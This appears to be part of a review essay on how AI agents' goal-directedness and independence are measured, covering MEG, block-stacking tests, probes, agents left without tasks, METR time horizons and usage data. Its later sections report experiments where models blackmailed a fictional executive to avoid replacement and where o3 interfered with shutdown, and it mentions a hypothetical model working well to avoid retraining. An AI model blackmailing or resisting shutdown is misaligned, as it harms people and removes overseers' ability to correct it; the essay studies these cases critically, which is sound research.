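$$\mathrm{MEG}=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a)-\log_2\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

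where 𝔼 means the average over what the mouse really does. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits, which are easier to read.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 90% of the time. A prediction that gives this move a probability of *q* has an average score of 0.9 log₂ *q* + 0.1 log₂ (1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is also 0.9, where it equals 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. The random prediction gives each move a probability of one half and always scores −1, so the difference is about 0.53 bits.

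If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so it scores 0 and the MEG is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If the mouse gets the cheese half the time, no prediction based on cheese does better than the random one, so the MEG is 0.

A mouse that gets the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.53, and one that always avoids it scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because reliable avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than reliable pursuit, though they mention that one could score avoidance as negative. Scores also add up over a series of decisions, to as much as 10 bits for ten two-way choices, so a high total may just mean the task was long.

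### The choice of candidate goals

A MEG score is always relative to a goal that someone thought to test. The table shows the formula applied to four mice and two candidate goals.

| What the mouse does | Score for getting the cheese | Score for ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Moves towards the cheese 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 1 |
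| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only for cheese would conclude that the mouse that always moves left had no goal.

MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested simulated agents that had to reach a target near a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of the best possible agent fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. When they instead used a program to find the goal that best fitted the agent's moves, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agents were heading for the nearest part of the target, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted their moves better than the goal the designers had set.

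The measure would be useless if it allowed every possible goal, since anything that behaves predictably would get the top score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in measuring how far a language model is directed towards producing the text it outputs. But a short list of goals may leave out the real one, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

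MEG doesn't separate goal-directedness from ability either. A mouse with a blocked nose might do everything it can to find the cheese and still go the right way only 60% of the time, which would give it a MEG score of just 0.03 bits.

### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with ability directly. They compare what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it fully used the abilities it has shown elsewhere:

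$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random stacking would give 15 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If it builds a 17.4 cm tower, it has achieved 2.4 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random stacking, so its goal-directedness score is 0.8. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

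The models worked in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but every reading contained a random error. There were four tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
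- Plan and execute: work out the two towers and also build them, while the software randomly changes about one action in five and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately to find out what a model could do. For example, they asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average result over 10,000 simulations to estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its abilities.

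The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

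Conversation length does not fully explain these results. Models often do worse in long conversations, so Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves.

Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at gathering information when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

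*GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, objects that the test is nearly too easy to be useful. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. This is a serious limitation, because a test on which the best models of early 2025 scored almost perfectly can't rank the much stronger models of late 2026. The method also works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, which excludes much real work.

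Long tasks also require an agent to stick to its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave agents a goal, then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The model always received the whole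 grid, so missing information couldn't explain a wrong move.

On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the goal's position, since a simple habit such as moving left would have failed on the altered grids.

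Arghal and colleagues then added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Another grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully override this association.

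To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, as others had done with Othello-GPT. Using the model's activity just before it began to reason, one probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. On average, it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their actual locations, but it was much worse at finding walls. Another probe predicted several moves at once. After the model had reasoned, this probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next move right only 41.5% of the time but predicted sequences of five or more moves better than it did afterward. The map also became harder to recover after reasoning, perhaps because the model no longer needed most of it once it had chosen a move.

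The decoded maps can help distinguish bad information from a lack of goal-directedness. Someone who walks to the wrong station because their map is out of date is still trying to catch a train. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map.

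However, the figure probably overstates the case. Two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck. The real grid also accounted for about 87% of the model's moves, compared with 82.5% for the decoded maps. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to the probe having to pick one square for the goal when its predictions were spread over several.

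It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a run with a different goal or model position. When they did this one layer at a time, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. The move always changed when they did it in every layer, but replacing all the activity for the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where targeted changes worked.

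### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model a researcher chose, not a property of the system itself.

- Goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a wide margin or to win quickly, and one victory can fit all three.
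- Other agents complicate the calculation. If two mice want the same cheese, one of them might move away from it as a bluff, and working out each mouse's best move soon becomes impractical.
- Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes, so a probe that works on one may fail on another.
- A goal may depend on the outside world. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus even if she doesn't know they are the same.

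Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They point out that one could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that goal, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Distinguishing meaningful goals from these requires a further principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

They are right that an observer has to make a choice, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A train passenger is stationary relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and there is a correct answer once you name the frame. Similarly, the mouse that always moves left scores 0 for cheese whoever does the calculation. Saying the rock has a goal adds nothing to the physics, as with Bennett's thermostat. Researchers can also test many questions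 about how specific a goal is, for example by offering the tennis player a choice between a slow but certain win and a quick but risky one.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even complete knowledge of how an agent behaves in one environment may not determine what it will do in another. They imagine a medical AI system that has learned exactly how well each of two treatments works and chooses between them. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the earlier results equally well. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The system would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learned,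 and nobody could predict its choice from its past behaviour.

Internal evidence could help, since a probe that revealed which model the system had learned would also reveal which treatment it would choose. The decoded maps in the grid study are a modest step towards this. But the researchers still had to decide what to look for, and they chose the location of the goal square. Finding that location is not the same as finding a goal, because the prompt labelled the square as the goal, and a system that only had to describe the grid would presumably represent the square too. A better test would give the system the same grids with different tasks and look for internal activity that changed with the task.

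Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and a second program couldn't tell from a network's parameters which task that network had learned. This is weak evidence about language models, partly because researchers usually probe a model's activity while it works on a problem, not its parameters.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection succeeds against the idea that every system has one true level of goal-directedness. It is much weaker against comparisons whose candidate goals and assumptions are stated in advance, and they accept that such measures can be useful.

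### Given goals and independent goals

Everitt and colleagues say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A high score is relevant to operational independence, because an agent that uses its abilities without prodding needs less supervision. It isn't evidence of goal independence, because the researchers supplied the goal, or of self-governance, because stacking blocks carefully when asked involves none.

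Low scores are harder to interpret. Post-training may have rewarded models for short answers or for finishing promptly, and a model that measures each block only once could be acting on that tendency. The useless key is similar, because nobody asked the model to collect it. These tendencies are the closest thing to goal independence in these experiments, but a habit that appears in one kind of puzzle is very weak evidence of a goal. If the model had the goal of collecting keys, it should look for them in unrelated tasks and work around obstacles to reach them.

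MEG could in principle detect a goal that nobody set, since researchers can test for any goal, but they would have to think of it first. The measure used by Everitt and colleagues couldn't detect such a goal if pursuing it required doing the assigned task well. For example, a model with the hidden goal of avoiding retraining might do excellent work so that its developers had no reason to change it. It would get the same perfect score as a model with no goal beyond the user's.

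## What do AI agents do when nobody gives them a task?

If an AI agent has goals of its own, they should be easiest to see when it has no other goal to pursue. Researchers have therefore told agents they could do what they wanted and recorded what happened. Agents built on the strongest models usually find something to do, and their choices depend heavily on the model. It is much less clear whether this shows goal independence, because permission to do anything is still a kind of instruction.

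### Ten cycles without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, running each three times. Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and write a final response, which served as a private note for the next cycle. The software then called the model again with the full history. The model couldn't run code, but it could store and search entries in a database and message a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation.

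Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

- Systematic production (7 runs): the agent gave itself a project. One agent using OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with "negative pheromones". It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by working through the code step by step.
- Methodological self-inquiry (4 runs): the agent experimented on itself. One using Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its notes about itself instead, and wrote up the failed prediction as a discovery.
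- Recursive conceptualization (7 runs): the agent philosophised about its own nature. One using Claude Opus 4.1 began with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every plank, and went on to theories of consciousness.

GPT-5 and o3 each engaged in systematic production in all three runs, and Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini divided their runs between self-inquiry and philosophy, and only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. Three of the six models therefore showed the same pattern every time, although each would have had about a 9% chance of doing so if the patterns had nothing to do with the model.

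This suggests that training leaves different models with different tendencies, though three runs per model is very few. Szeider also used settings that left little randomness in the choice of tokens, which makes runs of the same model more alike. (Grok's runs differed even so.)

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. The agents could easily have asked, since they could message the operator, but they had hardly any means of keeping themselves running.

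### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents bodies on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the position and shape of every object as text, and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. There was no score. Thirteen agents spent thirty hours there, each alone on its own copy of the island. All of them used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

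Every hour, the software restored the island and started a new session, so the agent lost its conversation and everything it had built. Only its files survived, including one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques. Another file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The researchers added the resets because agents in one long session became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Whenever an agent ended its turn, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

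The agents started out identically but soon diverged. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island, and four built towers of at least ten blocks. One set up cubes as bowling pins and threw the rock at them. Another spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, a different one each hour, including a butterfly and a sailboat. It had wrongly recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform. Some agents had idle periods when they answered the automatic message with a single full stop.

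Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with four signatures of play from research on people and animals.

- Self-imposed rules: one agent placed eight cubes in a ring and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- Repetition with variation: a simple game of throw and catch later gained new heights, timing rules and extra objects.
- Make-believe: one agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and stood where the hour hand should be.
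- Activity for its own sake, with goals held lightly: one agent celebrated 50 cycles of juggling, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, less than a single proper throw and catch. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

The juggling could equally show an agent taking its goal seriously. Cloos and colleagues describe only behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

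### Did the agents learn anything?

The researchers then gave the thirteen agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen new agents whose memory files were empty. In one task, the agents had to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with enough cubes for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. Eight of the experienced agents and two of the new ones built more than two towers. In another task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, while the new agents averaged 3.5. The experienced agents also did better at throwing a block onto the Spire from the ground.

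Experience didn't help agents build a single tall tower, and two experienced agents did worse than every new one. One of the weaker tower builders had a note that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this false belief from its files, its towers got taller.

Erasing true beliefs had the opposite effect. One agent's average fell from six towers to two when it lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, while its other scores stayed the same. Another had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. The researchers edited only three agents' files, but they tested each version five times on each task.

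These results are good evidence that the agents learned useful things nobody had told them to learn, although all of that learning was in their notes. This is an impressive degree of operational independence, but the results don't show why the agents chose one activity over another.

Activities also varied with the model. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 agents as a group spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. These models also ran in different coding assistants, so the model may not fully explain the difference.

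### How models and people choose goals

An island offers too many options for a precise comparison with people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game with only six options. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose a potion, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe worked. Knowing some recipes helped players work out others. At the end, players took a surprise test on every potion. The researchers compared 175 people, who were not paid to learn the recipes, with 50 runs each of five models, including Centaur, the model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments.

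To measure how varied a player's choices were, the researchers used entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of rounds in which the player chose potion *i*. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, and one who chooses all six equally often scores ln 6, or about 1.79. A player who chooses one potion in 39 of 40 rounds and a second potion in the other scores about 0.12. The table gives averages.

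| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as in the previous round | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of choices (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Used the right recipe while choosing freely | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Used the right recipe in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

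People typically tried several potions, learned their recipes and then practised them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and repeated it, so it did very well until the test required the other five. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, which means exploiting a known way to get a good score. That seems harsh, since nobody had asked GPT-5 to learn every recipe. Gemini's choices were the most like people's, though somewhat less varied.

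Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved most strangely. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list more often than any other, and in most of them it never found the recipe. The researchers had shuffled the potions between versions of the game, so this preference was for a position on the list rather than for any particular potion, and it would be odd to call that a goal.

The main differences remained when the researchers asked models to reason first or to act as a student in a study, and when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words. The newer GPT-5.4 played the game through a web page, as people had, and still chose the same potion 84% of the time, often without success. Stronger models exist as of late 2026, and these percentages may not apply to them. In any case, a model's goals could differ from a person's and still be its own.

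### Did the prompt ask for it?

In the prompt, Szeider described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explores ant colonies is roughly following instructions. But every model received the same prompt, so the wording can't explain why GPT-5 started projects while Opus 4.1 philosophised.

Cloos and colleagues tested this objection more directly. They ran five more agents with a much shorter system prompt and without the file that described the agent as curious, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the best control in any of these studies, but the agents still had a template for their notes that suggested recording hypotheses along with what would confirm or refute them. That template may have strongly influenced some of their "experiments".

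Weaker models depend more on encouragement. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), an agent built on a small model and asked to set its own tasks explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged this. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models, most of them small or older, by giving them folders of public-service records and prompts such as "Do what you want." In 80.3% of 1,800 runs, the agent reached its limit without writing a file, although it had nearly always read the records. In about a third of the runs, it said it needed an instruction.

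### What kept the agents going?

Software restarted Szeider's agents after every response, and the island agents received the automatic message whenever they stopped. Cloos and colleagues say that the model often signalled that it was done. They kept the message even in the runs without the curiosity file, so they had no control for its effect. The harness was therefore partly responsible for the thirty hours of activity, which don't show that an agent would have carried on by itself.

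But a request to continue doesn't mention bowling, so it can explain why an agent did something but not why it did that particular thing. Running agents in a loop isn't enough to produce projects either. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents could end a run at any time, and most neither ended it nor made anything.

### Were they following scripts from their training data?

Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the agents' apparent self-examination. People have written a great deal about robots that wonder what they are. The tasks that Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose look even more like patterns learned from training data. The agent wrote a calculator, a password generator and programs to check for prime numbers and palindromes, all of which are standard programming exercises.

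Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned how it worked. The memory-removal experiments support this, since no training text could have described the effect of throwing that particular rock. But the experiments don't show where the agents' choice of activity came from. An agent could learn real facts about the island while following a familiar script about a curious castaway.

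This objection is also weaker than it seems. A goal can come from others and still be one's own, as with the baker's daughter. If a script from the training data gave the model a lasting tendency to pursue a goal across many situations, the model could still have goal independence.

### Who decided that it was play?

Cloos and colleagues used one language model to label the agents' activities and another to score their play. Such judgements can be unreliable. When Szeider had six models rate the same agents' histories for conscious experience on a ten-point scale, the scores for some histories ranged from 1 to 9 across the models. Szeider also describes no independent check of the three patterns.

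The island study hid each model's identity from the judge and allowed it to count only actions in the simulated world, not an agent's descriptions of itself. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, on each signature of play. But these scores are totals across separate episodes, so an agent could score higher simply by doing more.

Much of the evidence does not depend on a judge's labels. The simulator recorded which agents reached the Spire, the skill tests counted blocks, and the potion game recorded every choice. Kozachek and Srivastava classified actions with fixed rules. The labelling objection therefore weakens the claim that the agents played, but hardly affects the evidence that they did different things and learned from them.

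### From chosen activities to independent goals

One island agent lost its ring in the sea and built a heart out of stones as a memorial. Its instructions were to keep doing whatever it wanted, and building the heart was one way of following them. In that respect, the heart resembles the unrequested test that a coding agent writes while fixing a bug, even though it may seem to meet the definition of goal independence because no user, operator or developer had set that goal.

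These studies show what agents do with free time, but none tested whether the agents return to those activities when they have other work. If an employee spends a free Friday afternoon tidying the archive, you would have to see whether she goes back to it on Monday, when she has other work to do, to find out whether she really cares about it. In one of the skill tests, a new agent built two towers, wrote that it had met its goal, and only then went exploring. This hints that exploring was how it filled spare time.

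Curiosity wouldn't prove independent agency either. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that varied behaviour can come from random sampling alone. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond, chooses actions that should improve those predictions, and keeps what it learns. In open-ended settings, it must also decide what to investigate. Some island agents arguably came close. One predicted that a block thrown while it was falling would not rise as high, tried it, and recorded the result. But developers could build a system to meet all these conditions, and its curiosity would be a goal they had given it.

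The juggling agent comes closest to self-governance in these studies, because it set a standard and corrected its behavior when it fell short. But it applied the standard only within a game, and there is no sign that it considered whether the game was worth playing.

An experiment could separate invited activity from goal independence in four steps.

1. Leave agents alone in several very different settings, with a neutral prompt, a way to stop and no message urging them to continue. Use recordings of what they do, not a model's opinion, to find outcomes that they keep bringing about.
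2. Pick one such outcome, such as making patterns. Start new agents with empty memories and give them an ordinary task in which making patterns has a cost, for example because it uses up blocks the task needs.
3. Block the usual way of making patterns and see whether the agents find another.
4. Repeat the test with the earlier agents' notes restored.

If the patterns were only a response to free time, they should disappear once the agents have a task. If new agents kept sacrificing part of the task to make patterns, and found other ways to make them when the usual one was blocked, that would be strong evidence of goal independence. The goal would probably be in the model's parameters, since the new agents had no notes. If the patterns returned only when an agent had the notes, the agent would have acquired the goal through its own activity, and a person could remove it by deleting the notes.

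## How independently do AI agents act in practice, and do they defy instructions?

AI agents work on assigned tasks, usually with a person who can stop them. They can now finish some software projects that would take an expert about a week, but people still direct most of what they do. Agents sometimes break their instructions, both in experiments and in real use. Most of these cases have ordinary causes, such as conflicting instructions or a mistake, but a few are harder to explain that way.

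### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. "Length" here means the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do most of the tasks, has the agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

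$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *s* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 10 hours and *s* is 1, the model has about a 27% chance of finishing a 20-hour task, and at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about 3.8 hours or less.

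The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can finish, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are more clearly specified than most jobs, and software can check the results. The experts timed on these tasks start without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced employee's.

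AI agents' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long those tasks take a person, have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

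The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Few tasks are long enough to test the best models, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in those times could more than double or halve a model's horizon. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

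Models do worse when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. METR rated the newer Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, so models are improving at this too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

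Completing long tasks shows an agent's ability more than its independence. A brilliant employee may still check with her manager before every decision. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) criticize tests of agents for mixing ability and independence, and propose measuring separately how far an agent can proceed without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. To find out how independently agents operate in practice, researchers have to look at how people use them.

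### How much freedom do people give agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude models, including sessions of Claude Code. Its main measure was the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

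The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rise came partly from better models and partly from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It concludes that models could handle more independence than people were allowing them.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users allowed Claude Code to act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watch for problems and step in when needed.

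Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, so Claude Code was following its developer's standard rather than governing itself.

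Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Anthropic also couldn't see any human review that happened later in a customer's software.

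A more recent figure comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The percentage counts changes rather than effort, so a one-line hint and a full day of joint work would both count as human involvement. It is consistent with agents doing most of the work on most changes, and also with people making all the important decisions.

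### Blackmail in a fictional company

Operational independence becomes more worrying if agents use it against the people they work for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In the best-known version, they instructed the model to pursue a goal, such as advancing American industry. The model then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

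The researchers had supplied the goal, so a model that blackmailed to protect it showed ruthlessness but not goal independence. However, many models still blackmailed when the company's plans no longer conflicted with their goal and being replaced was the only threat. This behavior is harder to explain by the assigned goal and looks more like an attempt at self-preservation.

The blackmail could also be role-play. The emails contained a secret affair, a deadline and a single piece of useful leverage, which is how a thriller would set up blackmail, so the model may have continued the story. But when Lynch and colleagues asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. This complicates the role-play explanation, because the model wasn't just giving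 testers the drama they seemed to want. Still, a system can follow a familiar script without treating it as a test, and the experiment couldn't show whether the tendency would appear in situations that didn't resemble a thriller.

### Do models resist being shut down?

In 2025, Palisade Research, another group that tests AI systems, ran a much simpler test. A model worked through basic mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that continuing would cause the computer to shut down, leaving some problems unsolved. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

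Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the model had received conflicting instructions. It was told to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, but not which mattered more. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, even over finishing the task, the model stopped interfering in their tests.

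This is strong evidence that o3 was mostly trying to complete its assignment. A system that cared about its own survival would have no reason to stop resisting when told which instruction took priority, but a system trying to follow its instructions would.

Ambiguous instructions may not explain every case, though. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* tested more models with clearer instructions. Interference became much rarer, but some models still interfered. It was more common when the prompt said that the model would never run again, which could reflect self-preservation or more role-play. The tests lacked a comparison with other instructions. If a model ignores an equally emphatic order to write in French just as often, the remaining cases are probably ordinary failures to follow instructions.

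### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise this whole line of research and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers took this as a new compound word. But she might have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, who had trained another chimpanzee, Nim, later studied video recordings and concluded that Nim was largely imitating his teachers.

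Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that developers don't want. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes. Some experiments lack a control condition, so a reader can't tell what the model would have done if the experiment hadn't put it under pressure. There is also little agreement on what counts as scheming. Describing models with words such as "wants" and "pretends" assumes what the research is meant to test.

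These are good criticisms, but they don't apply equally to every study. Palisade and Google DeepMind varied one instruction at a time, which is the right way to test an explanation. Lynch and colleagues reported rates over many runs and varied the threat and the goal. However, a rate of 96% in one scenario is evidence only about that scenario.

### Ordinary work under pressure

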